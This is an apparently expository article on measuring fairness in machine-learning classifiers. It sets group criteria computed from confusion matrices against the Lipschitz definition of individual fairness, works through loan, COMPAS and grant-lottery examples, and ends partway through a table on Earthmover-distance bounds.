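# Individual fairness, group fairness and the effect of class imbalance on their measurement

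## Classifiers, confusion matrices and group fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study, within machine learning, of whether systems that make or inform decisions about people treat them justly. Banks use such systems to screen loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts in the United States use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Researchers define just treatment mathematically in two main ways. Group fairness compares rates between groups, such as how often men and women get a loan or how often the system is wrong about each. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. Most measures in use are group fairness measures, and nearly all of those are calculated from a small table of counts called a confusion matrix.

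### From a score to a table

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. Given what a bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, it outputs "will repay" or "will not repay". Many classifiers use a score to do this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a system that computes a number for each person, where a higher number means a better chance of belonging to the class of interest, and then assigns everyone above a threshold to that class. Lenders use FICO credit scores in this way.

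Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice can be contentious. Lowering it means lending to more of the people who would repay, but also to more of those who would default. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. A 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" at 4. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that some critics thought this too low and preferred 7.

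Checking a decision requires a true label, a record of what the person actually did or was. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) distinguishes observed outcomes from human judgements. A college's record of who got in is a judgement by the admissions staff, while a record of who later graduated with high grades is an observed outcome, though it takes some years to collect. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The example below assumes that the bank knows whether every applicant repays, perhaps because it lent to all of them during a trial period.

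One of the two classes is called "positive", whether or not belonging to it is desirable. In the loan example, the positive class is the people who would repay, so a positive decision benefits the applicant. For COMPAS, the positive class is the people who reoffend, and a defendant can lose their liberty as a result of a positive decision.

Setting decisions against true labels gives four possible results. A true positive (TP) is an applicant who would repay and gets the loan. A false negative (FN) would repay but meets a refusal. A false positive (FP) gets the loan and defaults, and a true negative (TN) would default and gets no loan. The table that counts them is the confusion matrix. For questions of fairness it has to be kept separately for two groups: the protected group, which is the one at risk of discrimination, and everybody else. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in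 *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, treat the two tables as a single object with eight entries. Here is one for 200 loan applicants:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 10 | 10 | 8 | 72 | 100 |
| Other group | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people who belong to the positive class. It is 20 in 100 in the protected group and 50 in 100 in the other group. The gap might come from differences in income, from past discrimination or from faulty records, and the counts would be the same in each case.

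The imbalance ratio (IR) of the whole dataset is the number of positives divided by the number of examples, here 70/200 = 0.35. The group ratio (GR) is the size of the protected group divided by the number of examples, here 0.5. An IR of 0.5 means the two classes are the same size, and a dataset has class imbalance when one class is much rarer than the other. If one card transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, and frauds are the positives, IR is 0.01. Class imbalance is different from a gap in base rates. If both groups of applicants had a base rate of 35%, IR would still be 0.35, but there would be no gap. A gap in base rates makes fairness criteria conflict with each other, while class imbalance affects how the criteria behave as measures, some of them much more than others.

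### Six ways to compare two groups

A group criterion takes some rate from the confusion matrix and requires it to be the same in both groups. Brzezinski and colleagues write six popular criteria as differences, the protected group's rate minus the other group's. Zero means perfect fairness by that criterion, and the sign shows which group has the higher rate. With subscript *p* for the protected group, *u* for the other, and *n* for the size of a group:

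| Criterion | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | $\frac{TP_p+TN_p}{n_p}-\frac{TP_u+TN_u}{n_u}$ | 0.82 − 0.70 = +0.12 |
| Statistical parity | $\frac{TP_p+FP_p}{n_p}-\frac{TP_u+FP_u}{n_u}$ | 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 |
| Equal opportunity | $\frac{TP_p}{TP_p+FN_p}-\frac{TP_u}{TP_u+FN_u}$ | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Predictive equality | $\frac{FP_p}{FP_p+TN_p}-\frac{FP_u}{FP_u+TN_u}$ | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
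| Positive predictive parity | $\frac{TP_p}{TP_p+FP_p}-\frac{TP_u}{TP_u+FP_u}$ | 0.56 − 0.83 ≈ −0.28 |
| Negative predictive parity | $\frac{TN_p}{TN_p+FN_p}-\frac{TN_u}{TN_u+FN_u}$ | 0.88 − 0.64 ≈ +0.24 |

Accuracy equality, from Berk, Heidari and colleagues' *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), compares how often decisions are correct in each group. The bank is right about 82 of the protected applicants and 70 of the others. The higher accuracy isn't really an advantage for the protected group, because most of that group would default and the bank refuses most of them. Makhlouf and colleagues object that the criterion combines two kinds of mistake that rarely matter equally, refusing applicants who would repay and funding applicants who would default.

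Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, compares acceptance rates without considering who would repay, so it can be used when true labels are missing or untrusted. A version that divides the rates instead of subtracting them has roots in American employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio is 0.18/0.30, or 60%, so it fails this test. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier critics, raise two objections to statistical parity. A lender can satisfy it by matching acceptance rates, even if it selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. It also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ, since accepting exactly the people who will repay means accepting 20% of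 one group and 50% of the other.

Their own proposal, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. In the example, that chance is one in two for each group. Predictive equality, a term from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, requires the same for people who would default, and their chance of a loan is one in ten in both groups. Hardt and colleagues call meeting both conditions equalized odds, which this bank satisfies exactly.

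The two predictive parities compare how often acceptances and refusals prove correct in each group. Of the 18 protected applicants whom the bank accepts, 10 repay (56%); of the 30 it accepts from the other group, 25 do (83%). Refusals show the opposite pattern, since 88% of the refused protected applicants would have defaulted, against 64% in the other group. A loan officer who knows these figures has a reason to trust an acceptance less when the applicant is protected, even though the classifier has the same error rates in both groups.

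### Why the criteria conflict

So the same 200 decisions are perfectly fair by two criteria and unfair by four, and the four do not even agree on which group has the higher rate. No arithmetic slip or odd choice of numbers is behind this. Write *r* for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate (the share of repayers accepted) and FPR for the false positive rate (the share of defaulters accepted). A group's acceptance rate is then

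$$r \cdot TPR + (1-r) \cdot FPR.$$

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the acceptance rates differ by $(r_p - r_u)(TPR - FPR)$. For the bank, this is −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12, which equals its shortfall in statistical parity. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the bank accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a numerical example. An imaginary bank has 8,000 mortgage applicants, with base rates of 10% among younger workers and 33% among experienced ones. It preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Equalized odds and statistical parity both hold, but the selection is useless for predicting who will repay.

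Similar algebra shows that equalized odds does not always bring equal accuracy, contrary to a proposition by Makhlouf and colleagues. When two groups have the same TPR and the same true negative rate, their accuracies differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between TPR and the true negative rate. In the loan example, this is −0.3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = +0.12.

For the predictive parities the relevant formula is Chouldechova's. With PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who repay, and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of repayers refused, every group obeys

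$$FPR = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR).$$

The FPR is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the protected group and 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the other group. Now suppose the bank wants 83% of accepted protected applicants to repay, as in the other group. It could cut the false positives among them from 8 to 2, but their FPR would then fall to 2.5%, against 10% in the other group, which violates predictive equality. If it kept the 8 false positives, it would need 40 true positives, but only 20 people in the protected group would repay.

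Berk and colleagues isolate the cause differently, using an invented table for 1,000 women on parole in which every error rate is 40%. For the men, they double the number who fail on parole and keep the false positive and false negative rates at 40%. This change alone lowers the share of "will fail" predictions that are wrong from 40% to 25% and raises the share of "will succeed" predictions that are wrong from 40% to 57%. Retuning the classifier for men brings the share of wrong "will succeed" predictions back to 40%, but it also lowers the men's false negative rate to 20%, compared with 40% for women.

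In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. Some conflict of this kind was unavoidable because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in Chouldechova's data.

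The general result is called the impossibility theorem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score that corresponds to the same probability in each group cannot also have the same average in both groups among positives and the same average in both groups among negatives, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova proved the counterpart for yes-or-no decisions: when base rates differ, a classifier with equal PPV in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except in edge cases such as a classifier that never produces a false positive.

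Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximate equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which combinations a classifier can satisfy of the six criteria above and a seventh, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. (They call negative predictive parity "predictive equality", one of several terms the field uses in more than one sense.) When base rates differ, every pair can hold together, but only five of the 35 possible triples can, and no set of four can. Even that count is generous, since one of the five triples is statistical parity with equal opportunity and negative predictive parity, which the algebra above shows to be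 the lottery. Smola and Smola consider only scores that are informative but imperfect. For such scores, any two of three demands conflict when base rates differ: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in both groups.

Somebody therefore has to choose a fairness criterion, and the natural basis is how the decision will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended.

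### What the eight counts leave out

All six criteria depend only on the eight counts. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use the true label, the decision and the group, but not a person's features or how the classifier works. This is useful in practice because an outside auditor can compute all six without seeing the model or any application forms.

Obliviousness also limits what the criteria can detect. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations. In one, the most accurate score combines the applicant's financial record with group membership or a proxy for it, such as the languages a family speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups. Many people would call the first profiling and accept the second. Yet both situations can have the same joint distribution of labels, groups and scores, in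 which case any oblivious test gives the same result for both.

The loan table can also hide unfairness between two people. Of the twenty protected applicants who would repay, ten got a loan and ten did not. Suppose one who was accepted and one who was refused have the same income, debts and payment history. Treating them differently clearly violates individual fairness, but the table's eight counts are the same whether or not such a pair exists.

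## Treating similar people alike as a formal condition

Whether the bank wronged the refused applicant depends on how alike the two applicants are and how differently the bank treated them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed both as distances and required that the distance between two people's treatment never exceed the distance between the people themselves. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still calls this the canonical formulation of individual fairness.

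### The definition

The definition starts with a similarity metric, a function *d* that gives every pair of people *x* and *y* a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) measuring how different they are for the task at hand. Dwork and colleagues require only that distances are not negative, that *d*(*x*, *y*) equals *d*(*y*, *x*), and that everyone is at distance zero from themselves. Two different people can also be at distance zero, such as two loan applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, if nothing else matters for the loan. Because the metric is specific to a task, the same two people may be close together as borrowers and far apart as candidates for a nursing post.

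The classifier *M* gives each person a probability distribution over the possible decisions. A loan application has two possible decisions, so one number, *p*(*x*), the applicant's probability of acceptance, describes the whole distribution. The bank then decides at random, accepting the applicant with that probability. An ordinary classifier, which always returns the same answer for the same applicant, is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

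With *D* for a distance between two distributions, *M* is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y).$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. People at distance zero must have identical chances, and people close together must have nearly identical ones. The condition never requires the bank to treat different people differently. Giving everyone the same chance satisfies it under any metric, so a fair classifier always exists, though it may be useless.

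Other papers include a constant in the condition. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), the difference in predictions may be at most *L* times the difference between the people. This changes nothing important, since *L* can go into the metric. The paper also gives a version with two tolerances, in which people within ε of each other must get predictions within ε′ of each other, and treats the two versions as equivalent. They are not quite equivalent, because the tolerance version lets a classifier treat near-identical people as differently as ε′ allows and places no direct limit on pairs slightly more than ε apart.

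The definition leaves the ethical judgement to whoever chooses *d*, and Dwork and colleagues did not want that to be the company making the decisions. They had online advertising in mind. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups, one of them called "White Picket Fences", and that Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show. They worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers, which is illegal. So they designed a guarantee that did not depend on knowing anything about the company or trusting it. A regulator would impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and it would be public and open to revision.

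The company can still choose any classifier that satisfies the condition. Under the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit. Dwork and colleagues point out that lenders already use credit scores as metrics, and that colleges use combinations of grades and test results. Dwork and colleagues want these metrics published. They concede that obtaining a suitable metric *d* is among the hardest parts of the proposal, and that any real one will probably be only "society's current best approximation to the truth".

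### Two ways to measure a difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for *D*. Total variation adds up the differences in probability over all possible decisions *a* and halves the sum:

$$D_{tv}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{a}|P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the gap between two people's chances of acceptance. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1, and the bank gives one a 0.6 chance and the other a 0.8 chance. The gap is 0.2, which is larger than the distance, so the bank breaks the condition. If the first applicant's chance stays at 0.6, the second's must lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

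"Fairness Through Awareness" criticizes total variation for requiring a particular scale. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the metric used to compare people has to run from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones. A regulator who measured distance as the difference in annual income in thousands of euros would constrain almost nobody, because any two applicants whose incomes differed by €1,000 or more could get opposite decisions.

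The alternative compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$D_\infty(P,Q)=\max_{a}\,\log\max\left\{\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right\}.$$

Acceptance probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 differ by a factor of 1.33, but the corresponding refusal probabilities, 0.4 and 0.2, differ by a factor of 2. The distance is the log of the larger factor, log 2, or about 0.69. If the two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has an acceptance probability of 0.6, the second's must now lie between about 0.56 and 0.64.

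This relative distance has no upper limit. Two people are similar when the *d* between them is far below 1, and the condition is only a weak constraint when *d* is far above 1. Dwork and colleagues consider the relative distance potentially the better choice for this reason. They also show that total variation never exceeds it, so a classifier that is fair by the relative distance is also fair by total variation under the same metric.

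The relative distance, however, uses a ratio, which is infinite when only one of the two probabilities is zero. If one applicant has no chance of approval, everyone at a finite distance from that applicant must therefore have no chance either. A bank that uses the relative distance cannot refuse anyone with certainty unless it refuses everyone. The two distances also give different results when one of the decisions is rare.

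### Why a cut-off breaks the condition

A lender that accepts everyone with a credit score of 650 or more gives an applicant with 649 a chance of acceptance of 0 and an applicant with 651 a chance of 1, so the total variation between them is 1. The same holds for any two people on opposite sides of the cut-off, and every such pair less than 1 apart under the metric breaks the condition. The definition uses chances because a deterministic classifier can meet the condition only if it gives everyone the same decision or if the metric leaves a gap of at least 1 between the people it accepts and the people it refuses.

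Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a similar result for applicants who can respond to the rule. In their model, people know the cut-off and raise their scores to reach it if acceptance is worth the effort. Someone slightly too far below the cut-off does not try, while someone marginally closer does and is accepted. The jump in decisions therefore still exists, but at a lower initial score. For any constant, there are two possible applicants whose decisions differ by more than that constant times the distance between them. The effort applicants make jumps at the same point, from none to the full amount needed to reach the cut-off.

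Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random. Two applicants then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their scores. If the cut-off's probability density never exceeds a cap, the chance of this is at most the cap times the gap between the scores. Zuo and Khalili computed the distribution of cut-offs that makes the fewest errors under a given cap, and tested it on credit scores and on law students' bar exam results. The last column below gives the largest difference in expected decision per unit of distance over all pairs of people. The F1 score measures predictive accuracy and has a maximum of 1.

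| Data | Rule | F1 score | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed cut-off | 0.986 | 4.42 |
| Credit scores | Random, cap 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.10 |
| Law school | Fixed cut-off | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law school | Random, cap 1 | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law school | Random, cap 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 |

Enforcing fairness barely reduced accuracy on the credit data but reduced it considerably on the law school data, even with the loosest cap. For the fixed cut-offs, which give yes-or-no decisions, the worst ratio is one divided by the distance between the closest two people who got opposite decisions. A larger sample would probably contain a closer pair and so make the same rule look worse. The distance used is Euclidean distance between feature vectors, which is convenient but not a metric that the public or a regulator has agreed on.

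Randomising selection is not enough by itself to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Several research funding agencies, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, now award some grants by lottery. They usually fund the best proposals, reject the worst and give the rest an equal chance. This replaces the single jump at a cut-off with two smaller jumps at the edges of the middle tier, so the chances of two similar proposals on either side of an edge can still differ enough to break the condition. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) give an example with eight proposals and two awards, where one extra point from a reviewer raises a proposal's chance from 0 to 1/3. Using real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine learning conferences, they found that one point in one review could shift a candidate's chance by more than 0.3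 under existing lottery designs.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, note that a random classifier may treat the same person differently on different occasions, which seems unfair in itself. They look for ways to draw the randomness once and then use a fixed rule. One method gives each applicant a separate pseudo-random threshold. This keeps the total number of acceptances close to what the original chances of acceptance imply, but two near-identical people whose chances are close to 0.5 get opposite decisions about half the time. The other method draws one threshold for everybody. The probability that two people get different decisions is then exactly the difference between their original chances, so this method preserves all the fairness of the random classifier.

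A drawback of the single threshold is that if everyone's chance is 0.5, the bank accepts either all of them or none. Once drawn, the threshold is also a cut-off like any other, fair only in that nobody knew beforehand where it would fall. Wu and colleagues also prove that a random choice from a finite list of deterministic rules can never satisfy the condition exactly, unless every rule on the list treats everyone alike. The leftover unfairness is at least one divided by the length of the list, so with 1,000 cut-offs it is at least 0.001.

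The condition thus applies to applicants' chances of acceptance, not to the decisions they receive. In the earlier example, the bank accepted one of two protected applicants with identical finances and refused the other. If the bank's classifier is deterministic, their chances were 1 and 0, and the bank broke the condition. If the bank drew lots separately for each applicant with a 0.5 chance of acceptance, it satisfied the condition, although the decisions were the same in both cases.

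### Finding the best fair classifier

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, and a lender will want the most profitable. Dwork and colleagues let the lender state its loss from each decision about each person, then look for the classifier that minimises expected loss subject to the Lipschitz condition. This is a linear program, meaning that the expected loss and the limits are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, and standard software solves it efficiently. Under total variation, a yes-or-no decision gives two limits per pair, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) and the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. For 200 loan applicants, that makes 39,800 inequalities. The relative distance also gives a linear program, because its limits, *P*(*a*) ≤ *e*<sup>*d*</sup>*Q*(*a*), are linear in the probabilities.

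A case with three applicants is small enough to solve by hand. Place A, B and C on a line at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with *d* the distance along the line. The lender gains 1 from a loan to C, loses 0.5 on a loan to B and loses 1 on a loan to A, so it maximises

$$p(C)-0.5\,p(B)-p(A).$$

Without a fairness condition, it accepts only C. The chances of acceptance for A, B and C are then (0, 0, 1), and the value is 1. This breaks the condition twice, since C is 0.3 from B and 0.6 from A, but its chance differs from each of theirs by 1.

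Under the condition, C's chance can exceed B's by at most 0.3. If B gets no chance, C gets at most 0.3 and the lender's value is 0.3. Raising B's chance by 0.1 loses 0.05 on B but lets C's chance rise by 0.1, which gains 0.1, so the lender should raise B's chance until it is 0.3 above A's. After that, A's chance would have to rise too, and raising all three by 0.1 would gain 0.1 on C but lose 0.15 on A and B together. The lender therefore stops at (0, 0.3, 0.6), with a value of 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

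To check that nothing does better, rewrite the lender's value as

$$0.5\,[p(C)-p(B)]+0.5\,[p(C)-p(A)]-0.5\,p(A).$$

The first bracket is at most 0.3, the second is at most 0.6, and the last term is at most 0. The total is therefore at most 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

Requiring fairness reduces the lender's value by more than half here, partly because B now has a 30% chance of getting a loan on which the lender expects to lose money. C, a good customer, now has a 40% chance of refusal. Under the relative distance, the same three positions give A, B and C loan chances of about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.57, and the value falls to 0.05 because A's chance can no longer be zero. The comparison puts the relative distance at a slight disadvantage, since a regulator would probably choose larger values of *d* for it. Still, choosing a metric sensibly requires knowing which *D* it will be used with.

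In the total variation solution, the chances rise linearly with position. Goldberg and colleagues recommend a lottery that also raises the chance of an award linearly with a proposal's estimated quality, within the limits of 0 and 1. They cite a 2023 proof that this rule is exactly optimal when a funder must select a fixed number of candidates and the metric is proportional to the difference in their quality.

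The linear program assigns probabilities only to the people in the dataset, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending the solution to new people is a further problem. The fairness guarantee still holds after later processing that uses only the outcome of the draw. For example, if an advertising network assigns people to categories fairly and a bank then picks a credit card from the category alone, the choice of card is also fair.

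Classifiers that each treat similar people alike may violate that condition when combined, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition*. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1 from each other and both apply to the same two lenders, which decide independently. Each lender gives the first applicant a 0.1 chance of a loan and the second a 0.2 chance. Each lender satisfies the condition, because the gap between the chances is no larger than the distance between the applicants. But their chances of getting at least one loan are 0.19 and 0.36, a gap of 0.17, which exceeds that distance.

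### Ignoring the protected attribute

People often confuse individual fairness with leaving sex, race or another protected attribute out of a classifier's inputs. Dwork and colleagues call that approach "fairness through blindness" (later authors call it "fairness through unawareness") and reject it because other data can encode the attribute. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, requires only an address, and one study they cite predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends on Facebook.

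*Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023) nevertheless arrives at the same formula for both ideas: given a person's other features, the prediction must not depend on the protected attribute. Kamishima argues that the distance used by Dwork and colleagues ignores protected attributes. But Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow a metric that takes them into account, and mention colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives the example of a college that treats a score of 1500 from a disadvantaged group as equivalent to 1600 from the other group. A classifier has to know each applicant's group to treat these two applicants alike.

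The confusion is also a mistake in the other direction. A cut-off score of 650 that ignores sex and race satisfies Kamishima's formula because, as Kamishima acknowledges, the formula compares only people whose other features are identical. The cut-off still treats two similar people, with scores of 649 and 651, differently.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To answer, they need a causal model: a set of unobserved background factors *U*, and equations for how these and the protected attribute *G* produce the observed features *X*. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features *x* and attribute *g*, and for every alternative *g*′,

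$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}(U)=y \mid x,g)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}(U)=y \mid x,g).$$

The calculation's three steps are to infer the person's likely background factors from the data, change the attribute, and then recompute everything that depends on it.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone doesn't use race, but it still fails the counterfactual test, because changing a driver's race while keeping aggressiveness fixed changes the likely colour of the car and therefore the premium. In a linear version of the model, pricing by both colour and race is fair, because the insurer can infer aggressiveness from the two.

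This test compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, whereas the Lipschitz condition compares actual people, including two members of the same group. An insurer that could observe aggressiveness and refused everyone above a fixed level would be counterfactually fair, but it would break the Lipschitz condition for two drivers just above and just below that level. Conversely, if the metric places owners of red cars far from everyone else, the insurer can charge those owners more without breaking the Lipschitz condition.

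A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition is also counterfactually fair if *d* depends only on things that the protected attribute does not influence. People who match on those things are at distance zero and must have equal chances, so the classifier can use nothing else. Kusner and colleagues prove that any such classifier is counterfactually fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) finds a similar connection when researchers estimate a person's counterfactual by matching them with a real person from the other group who is close on such features. However, matching compares only the closest pairs, while the Lipschitz condition applies to all pairs.

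Some of the confusion comes from changing the protected attribute while leaving every other feature alone. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a counterfactual version of individual fairness that does this, and they call it a special case of the Lipschitz condition. In the insurance example, this would change the driver's race but not the colour of the car, so it would miss the problem. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the more general point that counterfactual and individual fairness become indistinguishable only if one ignores the connections between features.

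### Individualised assessment in law

Lawyers have an older idea with a similar name, that a decision-maker should judge each person on their own circumstances and not by generalising from others. German jurists call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Binns quotes the US Supreme Court in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) on "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses", and argues that individual fairness contradicts this ideal. An individually fair classifier still generalises, though from finer categories than sex or race, because it judges applicants by the outcomes of earlier people with similar features.

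A Finnish case shows the difference in practice. The lender Svea Ekonomi used a statistical score to refuse a man credit for an online purchase. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the score used gender, age, language and place of residence, and the lender did not assess the man's own finances. Equinet reports that the lender defended the practice on economic grounds. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* concludes that statistical data may not outweigh individual factors. *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026), from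 the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA, reports that some lenders have still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

A lender could have satisfied the Lipschitz condition without looking at the man's income, by using a metric over the same four features and varying applicants' chances smoothly. A conscientious loan officer who studied each file separately would come closer to what the tribunal wanted, but might well break the condition by reaching different conclusions about two very similar applicants.

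## When individual and group fairness agree and when they conflict

A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and badly violate statistical parity, or the reverse, because the Lipschitz condition is defined without reference to groups and statistical parity without reference to how similar two people are. How far the two criteria can diverge depends mainly on how far apart the similarity metric places the two groups.

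### Equal rates with unfair treatment

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways to treat individuals unfairly while keeping acceptance rates equal across groups, one of which they call reduced utility. Suppose the most talented students in the protected group study engineering and the less talented study finance, and the reverse is true in the majority. An employer who doesn't know this looks for talent in finance and recruits at the same rate from both groups. The employer gets the strongest candidates from the majority but misses the strongest from the protected group. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, because a finance degree is a sign of talent only in the majority.

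In the self-fulfilling prophecy, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of the protected group, so that their failure will seem to justify excluding the group later. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version that apparently happens in practice. Some firms know that auditors will count how many minority candidates they interview, so they invite enough but take less care to invite the best.

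Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets, and subset targeting exploits this. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of a protected group and of everyone else, but choose members of the protected group who are likely to want the product and other people who are unlikely to want it. Most of those who click will then be from the protected group. Parity for people with HIV would also not stop an advertiser from singling out those who have AIDS, if it compensated by showing the advertisement to fewer of the others with HIV.

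*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) reduces the problem to two kinds of applicant. Half of each group has features *u*, and the other half has very similar features *v*. A classifier that accepts everyone with *u* and nobody with *v* accepts 50% of each group but gives opposite decisions to nearly identical people. If applicants with the same features also repay equally often in both groups, this classifier satisfies all six group criteria.

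Requiring accuracy as well as parity helps with some of these cases. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker who wants the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity must select carefully in every group, which rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy. They do not claim that this prevents subset targeting. Their argument also assumes that the decision-maker wants accuracy, which the employer in the self-fulfilling prophecy does not.

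### How large a gap individual fairness allows

Dwork and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether a classifier that treats similar people similarly will have similar acceptance rates in both groups. Their answer uses the Earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. Picture each group as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1, spread over the positions of its members. Moving some earth costs the amount moved times the distance, and the Earthmover distance is the lowest total cost of turning one pile into the other. For groups *S* and *T*, with *h*(*x*, *y*) for the amount moved from *x* to *y*, it is

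$$d_{EM}(S,T)=\min_{h\ge 0}\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where the amounts leaving each *x* must add up to the share of *S* at *x*, and the amounts arriving at each *y* to the share of *T* at *y*.

The theorem assumes that differences in treatment are measured by total variation and that *d* obeys the triangle inequality. Then, whichever Lipschitz classifier the lender uses, the acceptance rates of two groups differ by at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart under *d*, some Lipschitz classifier produces a gap equal to that distance.

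A plan for moving the earth pairs members of *S* with members of *T*. Within each pair, the chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most the average distance over all pairs. This upper limit holds for every plan and is tightest for the plan with the smallest average distance. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that the limit is attainable. Finding the fair classifier with the largest gap in acceptance rates and finding the plan with the smallest average distance are dual problems with the same optimal value. Distances above 1 break the equality, because a gap in acceptance rates cannot exceed 1. The same upper limit holds for the relative distance, but Dwork and colleagues left an exact characterisation as an open question.

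The theorem gives the worst case over all fair classifiers, and a particular one may do much better. Place applicants on a line by their probability of repaying, with *d* the distance along the line. Half of the protected group is at 0.2 and half at 0.8, while everyone in the other group is at 0.5. The Earthmover distance is 0.3, since all the earth has to move that far. Three lenders could all satisfy the Lipschitz condition:

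| Applicant's chance of a loan | Protected group accepted | Other group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the probability of repaying | 50% | 50% |
| Zero up to 0.5, then rising one for one | 15% | 0% |
| Equal to the distance from 0.5 | 30% | 0% |

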